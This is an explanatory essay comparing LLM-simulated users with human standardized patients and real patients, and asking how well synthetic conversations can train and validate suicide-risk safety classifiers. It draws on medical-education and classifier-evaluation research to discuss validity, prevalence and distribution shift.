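# How faithfully simulated patients represent real users in AI safety training data

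## Standardized patients, simulated users and safety classifiers

A simulated user is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, instructed to write the user's side of a conversation. When the model plays someone ill or in distress, researchers usually call it a simulated patient. AI developers generate thousands of these conversations. They use some to train software that detects suicide risk in chats, and others to test whether that software, or the chatbot itself, responds as it should. The practice is understandable because real conversations of this kind are scarce and mostly off limits, but it assumes that what the model writes is close enough to what a person in that state would write.

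Medicine has leaned on a similar assumption since the 1960s, with human beings in the part.

### People who play patients

In 1963 Howard Barrows, a neurologist at the University of Southern California, introduced his students to "Patty Dugger", a paraplegic woman with multiple sclerosis, played by Rose McWilliams. Barrows based the character on a real patient at Los Angeles County Hospital, according to UMass Chan Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows, MD Introduces World's 1st Standardized Patient*. McWilliams learned to reproduce the patient's paralysis, abnormal reflexes, blind eye and anxiety, and used a checklist Barrows wrote to record what each student did. The idea came partly from another patient, who was annoyed by a hostile candidate in a neurology examination and took revenge by switching an abnormal reflex from one side of his body to the other.

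Medical schools across the country complained to Barrows's dean about his use of actors as patients, but they later accepted the practice. *Standardized Patients in Medical Education*, a later literature review, found that all but eight of 195 accredited US medical campuses advertised it online.

Barrows's definition requires the coached person to imitate a real patient, including body language and personality, so well that even a skilled clinician could not tell the difference. *The use of simulated patients in medical education* (Cleland, Abe and Rethans, 2009) quotes this definition and distinguishes simulated from standardized patients. Anyone who acts a patient realistically is simulating, but a standardized patient also performs the same way every time, and several people can learn to give the same performance. American educators call all such performers "standardized", while European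 and Asian educators call them all "simulated". Because AI researchers now use "simulated patient" for language models, "standardized patient" is the clearer name for the human performer.

Teachers use standardized patients so that students can practice taking a history, or telling someone they are dying, with a person who won't be harmed and is willing to repeat the exercise. Examiners use them because real patients vary in difficulty, which is unfair to candidates. In the usual format, the objective structured clinical examination, students complete a series of set tasks and all face the same cases.

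Researchers also send standardized patients into ordinary clinics unannounced. The clinicians have normally agreed to take part, but they do not know which patient is the actor. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* (Kwan, Daniels and colleagues, 2019) explains the advantages of this method. The researchers wrote the case, so they know the correct diagnosis, which an observer watching a real consultation does not. Every clinician sees the same patient, so doctors with sicker patients do not look worse. Clinicians also do not know when they are being observed, so they do not behave better because of it. Across several such studies, clinicians typically made the correct diagnosis less than half the time. In *Unannounced standardized patients* (Zabar, Hanley and colleagues, 2014), the actors assessed the physician, the medical assistants and how easy it was to find one's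 way around the clinic.

Phone calls by standardized patients are probably the closest parallel to a chatbot conversation. For the Dutch study *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, trained callers rang out-of-hours medical centres from their own homes in the evening. Each had a scripted problem, a personal situation (feeling anxious, for instance) and prepared answers to the questions staff should ask.

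### Language models that play users

A simulated user is based on a persona, a text that gives the model a condition, its severity, a biography and a way of speaking. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), from the company Sword Health, describes how the developers built personas from 583 mental health narratives in an existing collection. A language model inferred attributes such as gender, relationship status, symptom severity and trauma history from each narrative, then wrote a coherent background around them. For the risk cases, the developers added suicide risk factors, warning signs and protective factors to the instructions of the model playing the patient. That model also decided when to end the conversation.

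Developers simulate users in crisis partly because crises are rare in ordinary traffic. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations that include explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. That is 1.2 million people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, but a developer who sampled conversations at random would have to read a great many to find one of these.

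The real conversations that exist are private. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and wanted its simulated users to resemble real ones. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic helped by scanning real chats and sharing anonymized patterns, but not the chats themselves.

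Researchers also cannot easily produce new conversations, because they cannot expose suicidal people to an untested chatbot. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) calls testing on real vulnerable users at scale "neither ethical nor feasible".

Another advantage of simulation, which Kwan and colleagues also claim for their actors, is that whoever writes the persona knows what is supposed to be wrong with the patient. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) makes this argument for privacy research, where researchers can use the known facts to check what someone could recover from a conversation. For risk detection, the advantage is a little weaker than it sounds, because a persona with suicidal thoughts may not express them in any particular message.

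### What a safety classifier does

A safety classifier is a model that labels messages or whole conversations as safe or as showing a given risk. In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) describe one they built at Sword Health. It takes the user's latest message and the conversation so far as input and outputs one of three labels: safe, self-harm, or harm to others.

The classifier needs the conversation history because the same message can call for different labels. In an invented example, a user writes, "I gave the dog to my sister today. She'll look after him better than I can now." The right label is safe if the user has been complaining about a new landlord who bans pets, but self-harm if the user has spent the last half hour saying that nothing will get better.

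A flag can then trigger a change of tone, a list of crisis services, or a human review. On Claude.ai, Anthropic shows a banner directing the user to helplines and trained professionals. Its classifier also flags fictional scenarios centered on suicide, whereas MindGuard's categories are designed to identify imminent risk, so the two classifiers can disagree about a message even when both are working as intended.

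Several proportions describe a classifier's performance, and a real case helps to distinguish them. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs most of the researchers. Clinicians read 600 randomly selected real conversations without seeing any software's assessments, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The researchers compared the clinicians' labels with those of an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores conversations in place of a human rater. Ash's own safety classifier is a separate system, but the same calculations apply to both. The judge had flagged eleven conversations: all six that the clinicians had found and five others.

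Sensitivity is the share of truly risky cases that are flagged, here six out of six. With so few cases, the true figure could be as low as 54%. The false positive rate is the share of safe cases that are flagged, here five of 594, or under 1%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are risky, here six of eleven, or about 55%. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are risky, here 1%.

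Nearly half of the judge's alarms were wrong, despite its perfect sensitivity and very low false positive rate, because risky conversations were rare. Safe conversations outnumbered them by 99 to one, so even a tiny error rate on safe conversations produced almost as many flags as the real cases did. If half of the 600 conversations had been risky, the same judge would have been right in about 99 of every 100 alarms.

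In simulated data, the designer chooses the prevalence. About a quarter of the conversations in MindGuard's test set contain at least one unsafe message. The comparison with Ash's 1% is rough because MindGuard's figure also includes harm to others, but the difference is far too large for that to explain. In machine learning, a difference between a classifier's training or test data and the data it processes in use is called a distribution shift.

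Shifts in language are harder to spot than shifts in prevalence. One Ash user had developed a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colors showed how close the user was to acting. When later messages contained only the code, the safety classifier did not flag them, although the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources. If no designer thinks to put such a code in a persona, it becomes a missing behavior, something real users do that never or almost never appears in the simulated data. Nondisclosure, which means withholding or denying a symptom or an intention, may be another. People with suicidal thoughts may deny them, and a classifier has only the text as evidence.

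### What "valid" can mean

A simulated conversation that a psychiatrist finds convincing has face validity, which *A Framework for the Testing and Validation of Simulated Environments* defines as users' subjective view of how realistic a simulation is. Face validity matters a good deal for unannounced visits, because the method fails if doctors spot the actor. Cleland and colleagues cite detection rates of 0 to 18% among physicians. It matters less for training data, because a hundred conversations can each be plausible without together representing the people who use a chatbot. For example, the simulated users could all be articulate, cooperative and explicit. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, would drop the term altogether, and compare relying on superficial appearances to judging a car's speed by its color.

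Content validity is how well a test covers the range of cases it is meant to represent. A test set for suicide risk should include outright statements of intent, passive wishes to be dead and harmless metaphors ("I'm drowning in work"), in sensible proportions. Experts can check this against a list, as a panel of general practitioners did when they judged the Dutch telephone scenarios representative of the calls such centres get. The check depends on how well the experts know the range of real cases.

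Criterion validity means agreement with an outside standard, so testing it requires collecting data on that standard. For *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality*, Aung, Montagu and colleagues (2012) watched 20 practitioners in Myanmar examine a real child with a fever, then a doll whose "mother" was a trained actor. Scores agreed more than 90% of the time in every area except questions about earlier malaria medicines, which practitioners asked the actor much less often than they asked real parents. A panel of experts would not have found that difference by reading the script. The high percentages make the method look somewhat better than it is, since for general history-taking, agreement was 92% and the researchers calculated that 93% would be expected by chance.

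Cook and Hatala set out a framework by the measurement theorist Michael Kane that treats an assessment as a chain of inferences leading to a decision, and any of these inferences can fail. A developer who tests a classifier on simulated conversations and then releases it infers that the labels are correct, that the conversations are numerous and varied enough to represent the whole range of simulated cases, that performance on simulated cases carries over to real people, and that this performance is good enough to justify release. Adding more simulated conversations strengthens the first two inferences but not the third, which Kane calls extrapolation.

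A simulation is therefore valid or invalid only for a particular use. Cook and Hatala give the example of the PSA blood test, which doctors no longer widely recommend for finding prostate cancer in healthy men but still find useful for following patients after treatment. Similarly, a thousand simulated conversations might be more than enough to show that a classifier misses plain statements of intent and needs fixing, but provide no basis for estimating what fraction of suicidal users it will miss next year. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of crisis support built from conversations that clinicians, crisis counselors and other professional contributors invented, acknowledges that a high score "does not license deployment as a mental-health product".

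Yauger, Konopasky and Battista (2020), in *Reliability in Healthcare Simulation Setting*, found that educators train for consistency by getting each performer to repeat a case the same way and different performers to match one another. This makes an examination fair but doesn't make the portrayal accurate, and a language model can repeat the same mistake far more often than any group of actors could.

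### Two gaps

A language model simulating a patient differs from a person acting the same part, and that person differs in turn from somebody who is really unwell.

MindGuard's test set shows how easily the second gap is overlooked. Farinhas and colleagues trained their classifiers on conversations in which a language model played the patient, then tested them on human writing. They recruited ten licensed psychologists to chat with an AI therapist while playing patients of seven types, at low and at high risk. The classifiers scored up to 0.982 on a scale where 1 means that every unsafe message ranks above every safe one, which is good evidence that they had learned more than the quirks of machine-written text. But the psychologists were acting, and nobody in the test set was in crisis. Their conversations are an acted human reference, meaning a human standard produced by people playing a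 part, and comparison with such a reference can measure only the first gap.

The comparison cannot detect ways in which the model and the actor both differ from real patients, and there may be many. Both work from a description of a patient. Clinicians often contribute to both descriptions, so a behavior that clinicians seldom see or do not think to write down will be missing from both portrayals. A simulated patient that matched the psychologists perfectly would differ from the psychologists' patients in all the same ways the psychologists do.

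Standardized patients differ from real ones partly by design. Kwan and colleagues note that they learn to present their symptoms in a way that should not mislead the doctor, while many real patients give a very confused picture. The gap between simulated and standardized patients therefore can't simply be added to the gap between standardized and real patients. A simulated patient that rambled and contradicted itself would look like a poor imitation of a well-trained actor, but might for that reason be closer to a real patient.

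Medicine has been slow to establish how wide the second gap generally is. More than forty years after Patty Dugger, Cleland and colleagues knew of no study with a robust design, such as a randomized trial, that compared the performance of standardized and real patients. A chatbot developer could in principle skip the actor and compare simulated users directly with people in crisis. The companies that run the chatbots hold the conversations needed for this comparison. Stamatis and colleagues had 20,000 such conversations and published their counts, but withheld the transcripts to protect the people who wrote them.

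## How well actors reproduce a written case

An actor may fail to resemble a real patient because the written case misrepresents patients or because the actor departs from it. Medical educators know far more about the second problem, because they can check a performance against the script without a real patient for comparison.

### From script to clinic

*The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) Standards of Best Practice (SOBP)* (Lewis, Bohnert and colleagues, 2017) asks educators to base cases on authentic problems, consult subject experts and avoid stereotyping the people a case represents. The case gives the actor a backstory, a medical history, a demeanor, symptoms to simulate and cues. How closely the actor must follow it depends on the purpose. For a high-stakes examination, educators train actors to perform the case the same way each time. In ordinary teaching, they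 give the actor more freedom to respond to the student. Lewis and colleagues consider the freer performance more authentic, so standardization makes a case somewhat less realistic even when everyone does the job well.

Text consultations resemble chatbot conversations even more closely than the Dutch phone calls do. In *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, Song, Gong and colleagues (2024) had ten actors message doctors on Chinese telemedicine platforms about hives or an absent child's diarrhea. Each script had a background story, an opening statement, a medical history in question-and-answer form, lines for pressing a doctor who had offered no diagnosis or prescription, and a closing. The researchers had three dermatologists and three pediatricians check the drafts' medical content, then assigned two professors to each script to make the language fluent and colloquial.

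The question-and-answer part also specifies what the actor holds back. In one of the Dutch cases, the caller says that their five-year-old son vomited a few minutes ago and asks whether to give him paracetamol. If the person taking the call asks about a head injury, the caller is grateful for the reminder and says that the boy fell while playing that afternoon and has a swelling on the back of his head. Otherwise, the caller doesn't mention the fall. A real parent might mention it without being asked, or forget it even when asked. The actor's disclosure depends only on the question, so the call tests the person taking it.

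Researchers choose performers partly because they are unlikely to stand out. In *Using Unannounced Standardized Patients to Assess the Quality of Tuberculosis Care*, Zhao, Gillani and colleagues (2025) avoided professional actors. They trained 32 members of the Pakistani public for two months, held dry runs, and kept 23 to present one of four tuberculosis cases to private doctors. In *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2022) wanted people for clinics in rural Sichuan who knew the local dialect and had no friends or relatives working there. Volunteers also had a medical examination, so that no symptom of their own would mislead a doctor.

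Actors' training time varies widely. Zabar and colleagues gave the actors they sent into a New York clinic four hours of training on the role and three on the checklist they would fill in afterwards. Song and colleagues trained theirs for a week. New performers at the University of Pittsburgh complete 16 hours of general training before they learn individual cases, according to *Optimizing evidence-based practice implementation*. Training time is a poor guide to quality, though, because an experienced performer may need only an afternoon to learn a role that takes a beginner weeks.

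Meng and colleagues had their actors memorize the script, rehearse it indoors and then try it in the field. The researchers used two pretests to add answers to questions the script had not covered. This matters because a doctor can ask anything, and an actor who has to improvise may give a different answer each time.

Even a well-trained actor can drift, gradually departing from the script over repeated performances. In Sichuan, an investigator checked the recording after every visit and, if the actor had made a mistake, sent the actor straight back to the clinic to correct it. Zabar's actors carried hidden recorders and discussed each visit with a coordinator.

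Recordings can also reveal mistakes in an actor's report of the visit. An unannounced actor has to fill in a checklist of what the clinician did from memory, and can get it wrong even after playing the role perfectly. In *Using standardised patients to measure physicians' practice* (Luck and Peabody, 2002), actors secretly taped their visits to Californian doctors so that an independent reviewer could compare the tapes with the checklists. *The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments* (Zeng, Cai and colleagues, 2022) cites figures for a set of Chinese cases in which the actors were more than 90% faithful to their roles and 88% accurate on their checklists.

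### Sixteen actors on video

Overall percentages like these don't show what the errors are. Baig, Beran and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients*, checked performances item by item. They filmed part of a ten-station examination in Alberta in which 142 graduates of foreign medical schools competed for residency positions. To handle that many candidates, the organizers ran four copies of the examination in parallel, each with its own actor for each case. The researchers chose four cases, played by sixteen actors who all had previous experience of such examinations.

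The cases were a man with chest pain caused by acid reflux, a young woman with an ectopic pregnancy, a woman worried about her father's memory, and a teenage girl asking for contraceptive pills. For each actor, the researchers selected the first, middle and last encounters of the morning and of the afternoon. Two family physicians compared the videos with the script and marked each item "yes", "yes, but" or "not done". A third physician reviewed the items they disagreed on.

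The actors mostly got the words right, but their facial expressions and tone of voice were less reliable. All four women playing the worried daughter cried on cue in all 24 encounters, but one of them never had a facial expression that the physicians found appropriate when she answered questions about her father's memory. The men playing patients with chest pain were supposed to sound anxious about a heart attack, but received an unqualified "yes" for this in only five of 24 encounters.

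For the ectopic pregnancy case, Baig and colleagues also filmed two actors at a second site, where a different trainer used the same guidelines. Only one of the six actors appeared to have the swollen abdomen the case required, and most did not grow lethargic toward the end as instructed. Camera angles made some of these physical signs hard to judge.

An error that matters more for an examination is volunteering information that a good candidate would ask for. The actors playing the ectopic pregnancy case volunteered their gynecological history in at least 20 of 36 encounters. One of them also volunteered details of her main complaint to every candidate, and the other five never did, so her candidates got an easier examination.

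Baig and colleagues report total accuracy between 42% and 89%, well below the 93.4% that Tamblyn and colleagues found in 1991. But Baig's totals are misleading because the researchers gave actors points for volunteering information. In the case of the worried daughter, a flawless actor would score 24 out of 54. The highest scorer got 28 by doing everything right and also volunteering four things she should have withheld. The results for individual items do not have this problem.

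In both studies, actors had the most trouble with the physical side of a role. Tamblyn's actors improved over their first few performances and got worse after the seventh to tenth, but Baig and colleagues found no real change during the day. Baig and colleagues could not tell whether the actors' errors affected who passed, because they did not have permission to use the candidates' scores.

Despite these errors, the physicians rated every actor at least "ok" overall. Asking experts only whether a simulated patient seems realistic will probably miss specific errors in the same way.

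Most of the actors' errors in Alberta involved the face, voice or abdomen, so they could not occur in a typed conversation. Errors in what to reveal and when could still occur, and these made the examination there easier for some candidates.

### What detection rates measure

Unannounced visits provide another test, since the clinician may notice that the patient is an actor. Detection rates range from zero to 43% of visits. Kahan, Liu and colleagues (2004) reported the 43% rate for actors posing as problem drinkers in *Family Medicine Residents' Performance with Detected Versus Undetected Simulated Patients*.

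| Study | Contacts | Detected | How the researchers found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* | 357 phone calls to 17 Dutch centres | None | Letter to each centre after the study |
| Song and colleagues | 594 text consultations | None | No doctor voiced a suspicion |
| Zhao and colleagues | 168 visits to 44 doctors | 3.6% | Warned doctors in advance, then revisited them |
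| Zabar and colleagues | 60 clinic visits | On average 22% of residents, no medical assistants | Reports from residents and assistants |
| Kahan and colleagues | 104 visits to 56 residents | 43% | Survey of residents after the visits |

Some of these zero detection rates are weak evidence. Song and colleagues reported zero because no doctor voiced suspicion, but a doctor with doubts about a patient on a telemedicine platform has little reason to type them out. The Dutch researchers asked about suspicions, but they asked the centres rather than the call handlers, and up to a year after a call, so a suspicious handler would have had to remember the call and tell someone.

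Zhao and colleagues ran a stricter test before their main study. They told 44 doctors to expect an actor within two months and asked them to write down the name of any patient they thought was acting. The doctors identified none of the actors playing patients with a simple cough and fever, but about one in ten of those playing patients with suspected drug-resistant tuberculosis. An average detection rate across cases can therefore hide a role that doctors find less convincing.

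A detection rate measures how often clinicians correctly identify actors, so it needs to be read alongside how often they mistake real patients for actors. Zhao and colleagues counted only correct identifications. If doctors suspect real patients just as often as actors, they cannot tell the two apart, and if they suspect nobody, they may not be looking for actors. A hurried clinician also gives the actor few chances to make a mistake. The Dutch call handlers asked on average only 21% of the questions that a panel of general practitioners considered obligatory, so most of the callers' prepared answers went unused.

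Some of Kahan's residents said they recognized the actor because the actor "did not act like a drinker", and others because the actor came from a different social class than the clinic's usual patients. The observation about class may well have been accurate, but the first reason depends on the resident's idea of how a drinker acts. Kahan and colleagues advise researchers to make the role conform to what physicians expect. This is sensible for avoiding detection, but it could make the portrayal less representative, because an actor who matches a stereotype might seem more convincing than a real drinker who doesn't.

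A low detection rate does show that clinicians were treating the actor as they would any other patient. This matters because Kahan's residents scored substantially higher on the visits where they had spotted the actor, even when the researchers compared two visits to the same resident. Zabar and colleagues found no such difference, but their residents mostly identified the actor after the visit, often by talking to one another, when it was too late to change the care they had given.

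Many studies do not report detection. Howley, Szauter and others proposed reporting standards for research with standardized patients in 2008. *A systematic review of the use of unannounced standardized patients (USPs)* (2025) still found no information about detection in 48 of the 128 articles it examined. Only 62% described any measure of reliability or fidelity, so readers of the rest have to trust that the actors performed as trained.

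### Actors as the standard for other measures

Researchers trust standardized patients enough to judge other measures of care against them. The usual alternatives are the medical record, the clinician's own account, and the vignette, a written case that the clinician works through on paper or with an interviewer. Each can be wrong in different ways. For example, a doctor may do something without recording it, or describe what they intend to do instead of what they usually do.

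In 2000, Peabody and colleagues published a comparison of vignettes, medical charts and visits by actors as measures of the quality of care. It covered 20 primary care doctors at two American clinics and 160 visits by actors portraying patients with back pain, diabetes, lung disease or heart disease. According to *Vignette Research Methodology*, the doctors' answers to vignettes were closer than their charts to the quality of care the actors recorded. This result helped to justify the use of vignettes, which are much cheaper than actors.

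In *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues (2009) found fifteen reports that compared charts, patients' accounts or clinicians' accounts with direct observation. Six used standardized patients as the standard, but they provide less evidence than six separate studies would, because three of them, including Peabody's, describe the same 20 doctors and 160 visits. The accuracy of charts and patients' accounts varied widely between clinical actions.

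Hrisos and colleagues judged that only four of the fifteen reports used suitable statistics. A common mistake was to rely on correlation. If every chart omitted exactly two of the things a doctor had done, the charts' counts would correlate perfectly with the actors' counts, although every chart would be wrong. The reviewers also found that some of the direct measures failed their validity criteria. For actors, these criteria included training, whether doctors detected them, and how closely the case matched real presentations of the illness.

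Zeng and colleagues tested virtual patients as a substitute for actors, using interactive software with menus and keyword searches, not language models. Eighty Chinese primary care providers who had unknowingly seen an actor later worked through the same case on a phone or computer. Agreement between the two assessments was low, at 0.37 for history taking and roughly zero for laboratory and imaging tests, where 1 is perfect agreement.

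The software's design was probably part of the reason. For the same medical case, providers carried out 11% of the physical examinations that the guidelines called for with the actors, but chose 34% with the software, which displayed every possible examination as an option. Zeng and colleagues used the actors as their standard, so they counted the disagreement against the software, but their comparison could not show how either one differed from a real patient.

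Another possible reason is the know-do gap, the difference between what clinicians know and what they do with patients. To measure it, Meng and colleagues first gave providers in rural Sichuan a vignette about diabetes or angina, with an interviewer reading out the patient's answers. A month later they sent in actors who used the same scripts.

In written vignettes, 48.2% of providers at township health centers correctly diagnosed type 2 diabetes, compared with 2.1% in consultations with actors. The size of this gap depends on a strict definition of a correct diagnosis. About 80% of the actors with diabetes symptoms left with a diagnosis of diabetes, but only 4% left with one that specified type 2. For angina, the rates of correct diagnosis were similar, at 23.8% in vignettes and 25.5% with actors. A firmer finding is that, for both diseases, providers asked fewer of the recommended questions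 and gave worse treatment in consultations with actors than in their vignette answers.

### What a fixed case can measure

In all these comparisons, the patient stays the same while the clinician, or the method of testing the clinician, changes. The Dutch telephone study shows how much this can reveal. Six of its seven cases formed pairs that differed in a single answer. When a vomiting child had not hit his head, call handlers gave the appropriate advice, to look after him at home, in 96% of calls. When he had hit his head and needed to be seen that evening, they gave the appropriate advice in 2%. The percentages were the same for two nosebleed cases that differed only in whether the patient had unexplained bruises. The call handlers were telling nearly everyone to stay at home, so the high scores did not come from careful questioning. Ordinary calls would rarely show this so clearly, because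 real callers differ in many ways at once.

The study's overall result, appropriate advice in 58% of calls, is much harder to apply to real callers because it depends on the mix of cases. It averages four cases that needed only advice, where the call handlers were nearly always right, and three that needed a visit, where they were right about one time in ten. For practical reasons, the researchers left out cases needing immediate care or a home visit. They included the nosebleed with bruises because it could be life-threatening, although some of their own experts thought it quite uncommon. The 58% is therefore not an estimate of how often people who phone these centres get the right advice.

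To decide how many calls they needed, the researchers calculated a generalizability coefficient, which is the variance in scores between centres divided by the total variance, including the variance due to cases and repeated calls. With three calls per case, the coefficient was 0.9, meaning that about nine tenths of the variation would reflect real differences between centres. That is excellent for comparing centres, but the calculation does not include variation among real callers, and repeating the calls would not add it.

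Zhao and colleagues are similarly cautious about their actors' 3,321 visits in Pakistan, of which doctors managed 39.4% correctly. Real tuberculosis patients choose their doctors by price, reputation and personal connections, but the researchers assigned each actor to a doctor. The visits are good evidence of how those doctors handle four presentations of tuberculosis, but weaker evidence of the care the average patient receives.

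A developer can similarly use a fixed set of acted conversations to find out which of two safety classifiers catches more of the messages that both should catch. The percentage each catches still depends on who chose the cases.

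## How acted patients differ from real ones

An actor can follow a script exactly and still behave unlike the patients it describes. To measure that difference, researchers need to observe actors and real patients in the same setting and apply a common measure. They have usually compared how students or clinicians perform with each, because medical schools care about that performance, so the evidence about the patients themselves is mostly indirect.

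### The same task with actors and with patients

In *Influence of using simulated or real patients on undergraduate medical students* (Britz, Koch and colleagues, 2022), 146 medical students in Frankfurt practiced taking a history and explaining an operation to a patient. One group practiced with actors and knew it. Another practiced with actors whom all the students and tutors believed to be real patients. The rest practiced with real patients, who described their own illnesses. Five to twelve weeks later, 131 of the students took a practical examination, marked by surgeons who did not know which group each student had been in. The groups' scores did not differ significantly.

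Deceiving one group was a good idea because it separates what the patient does from what the student believes about the patient. But the "real" patients also came from the university's pool of actors. Britz and colleagues recruited them there to give all the students equally practiced feedback, so they compared actors playing a role with actors talking about themselves. The dean's office had put the students into groups, which meant the researchers could not randomize them individually. Students from every group had probably also talked to real patients on the wards before the examination. With 39 to 50 students per group, the study would probably have missed a small difference.

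The result is still reassuring for anyone who teaches communication with actors, but it is weak evidence that the actors were realistic, because a student can learn to take a good history from a rather unrealistic patient. The same applies to a comparison described in *Using conversation analysis to inform role play and simulated interaction*, where health professionals on a communication course showed similar skills with standardized and real patients.

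Bard, Forsberg and colleagues (2023) did find a clear difference when they recorded the same 36 clinicians with actors and with real clients, in *Clinician motivational interviewing skills in 'simulated' and 'real-life' consultations differ*. The clinicians were Swedish cattle vets and the clients were farmers, so the setting is very different from a suicidal person talking to a chatbot, but the measurements are unusually detailed. The vets were learning motivational interviewing, in which the clinician draws out the client's own reasons for changing something. Each vet took three phone calls from actors playing farmers who were unsure whether to make a change, and recorded about five visits to real farms. Professional coders scored the conversations from 1 to 5.

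The vets scored higher with the actors than with the farmers on empathy (2.95 against 2.27), partnership (3.12 against 2.05) and drawing out reasons for change (2.63 against 1.58). It is hard to say how much of the difference was due to the actors' behavior. The actors phoned, while the farmers talked to the vets in person, often about several problems at once. The vets already knew the farmers and may have told them what to do out of habit. They also knew the phone calls were role-play, and Bard and colleagues cite research in which clinicians exaggerated their empathy in such exercises.

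The vets' ranking held up better than their scores. Bard and colleagues sorted the 36 vets into four skill groups, with lower thresholds for the farm visits, and five changed group between actors and farmers. Those five were more than a quarter of the 18 trained vets. The other 18 had not yet been trained and were all in the bottom group both times, which makes the overall agreement less impressive.

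Bard and colleagues summarize two earlier studies of human healthcare that found weaker correlations. In one, clinicians' scores with role-played and real patients correlated at only 0.05 to 0.27. In the other, the average correlation was 0.4, and therapists' scores varied much less across simulated patients than across real ones. This difference in variation is probably the most relevant finding for training data, since it suggests that real patients differ from one another in ways that simulated patients do not.

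### What untrained patients say

*Consulting properly rather than acting* (Kearney, Johnston and colleagues, 2022) reports on final examinations at a British medical school that uses both actors and real patients. A researcher watched 32 hours of these examinations, which involved about 75 actors and 80 real patients, and held 17 interviews with participants.

When a student asks an actor where the pain is, the actor names one spot. If the student then asks whether it spreads, the actor names another, and the student gets the mark for "radiation". A real patient might say straight away that the back of the head and the back of the neck hurt, because patients do not divide pain into location and radiation. The actors' scripts often covered a single symptom, and the actors had picked up medical terms and the habit of scoring pain from 1 to 10. Real patients mentioned things nobody had asked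 about, such as feeling hungry and sweaty, and made connections that the students did not, such as between low blood sugar and postnatal depression. One real patient did not know what medication they were taking. Some students complained that the real patients had not been properly prepared, which Kearney and colleagues take as a sign that the students had come to expect patients to talk like actors.

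Kearney and colleagues present these differences in composite dialogues drawn from notes and interviews, so the dialogues do not show how common each difference is. Students and examiners also described the consultations with real patients as more natural, but they knew which patients were real. The Frankfurt students did not know, and they never spotted the actors. Kearney and colleagues work at the school and argue for using real patients in examinations, so they may have noticed the actors' faults more readily than the patients'.

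Some researchers use stand-ins only for the patient's opinion of the clinician. These stand-ins, called analogue patients, watch a recorded consultation and rate it as if they were the patient. A review of the literature up to February 2012 found 34 such studies. Analogue patients mostly liked what real patients like, such as warmth and attention to their concerns. One exception was that analogue patients disliked an exchange of information when the news was bad, while real patients mostly valued it.

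Analogue patients also gave much lower ratings than real ones. Their average rating across 20 studies was 54 out of 100, while real patients' satisfaction in another meta-analysis was 80. In a direct comparison, patients rated their own consultations an average of 5.8 on a six-point scale, and people watching recordings of the same consultations rated them 4.0. The two sets of ratings were correlated, so, as with the vets, the substitutes were better at ranking consultations than at matching the actual scores.

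The reviewers welcomed the lower ratings because scores clustered near the top cannot distinguish good doctors from very good ones. They also suggested that real patients rate so generously because they may feel dependent on the doctor. Neither actors nor people watching a video need the doctor in this way.

*An overview of and approach to selecting appropriate patient representations* (2020), a Swiss literature review, concludes that actors are the first choice for examinations that students can fail, both for fairness and to spare real patients. It judges carefully prepared actors authentic enough, and adds that research often does not support the limitations people perceive in them. However, few studies compare actors with real patients directly, and many of those measure the student, so the lack of support may reflect gaps in the research as much as the quality of the actors.

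### Psychiatry and counseling

Doubts about acted patients are greatest in psychiatry, where most of a clinician's evidence is what patients say and how they say it. Piot, Attoe and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation Training in Psychiatry for Medical Education*, favor simulation but set out the objections at length. People with mental disorders can have contradictory thoughts and feelings, and they do not plan how to present them to a doctor. They may also be unsure of the answers the psychiatrist is looking for. An actor has memorized the case and knows what is wrong with the character, which makes it difficult to be truly unsure.

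Piot and colleagues also distinguish an authentic portrayal from a valid one. A slightly exaggerated performance that leaves out the patient's ambivalence may convince a student, who has met few patients, but not an experienced psychiatrist.

This makes students' ratings hard to interpret. For *Standardized patients in psychiatry* (Himmelbauer, Seitz and colleagues, 2018), 529 students and 29 teachers in Vienna rated actors in four roles: depression with suicidal tendencies, anxiety, borderline personality disorder, and physical symptoms with a psychological cause. Ratings were high throughout, but students rated the depression role slightly lower than the anxiety and physical symptoms roles, by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

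The depressed patient is the role a developer of suicide classifiers would most want actors to get right, but the ratings can't establish that they got it wrong. Himmelbauer and colleagues suggest that students may have marked the role down because depressed people are withdrawn and hard to empathize with. If so, the actors may have been playing it well. There were too few teachers to check whether they agreed, and nobody compared the actors with real depressed patients.

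Another worry is that an actor's emotions have no consequences. A patient who admits to suicidal thoughts may end up in hospital or have to explain themselves to their family, but an actor playing that patient faces neither. For *Meeting a human, not a medical condition*, Potts, Gupta and Daly (2026) asked three actors about sixteen psychiatric assessments in Montreal in which they had played patients. Each assessment lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The actors said they came to trust some of the psychiatrists and not others. One actor, whose character had taken an overdose after a breakup, lost trust in a psychiatrist who seemed to think she was overreacting. Another said he would "shut off" when a psychiatrist imposed himself.

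So actors do respond emotionally, and they are not always as compliant as critics fear. But Potts and colleagues had only three actors and no real patients for comparison, and the psychiatrists knew the patients were acting. The actors also risked nothing by trusting a psychiatrist.

Most simulated patients become cooperative if the student is good enough. In *Simulation-based learning in psychiatry for undergraduates at the University of Zimbabwe*, psychiatric nurses playing patients were told to give monosyllabic answers at first and become more forthcoming depending on how the student communicated. This is a sensible way to reward good technique, but some real patients remain monosyllabic however well the student does.

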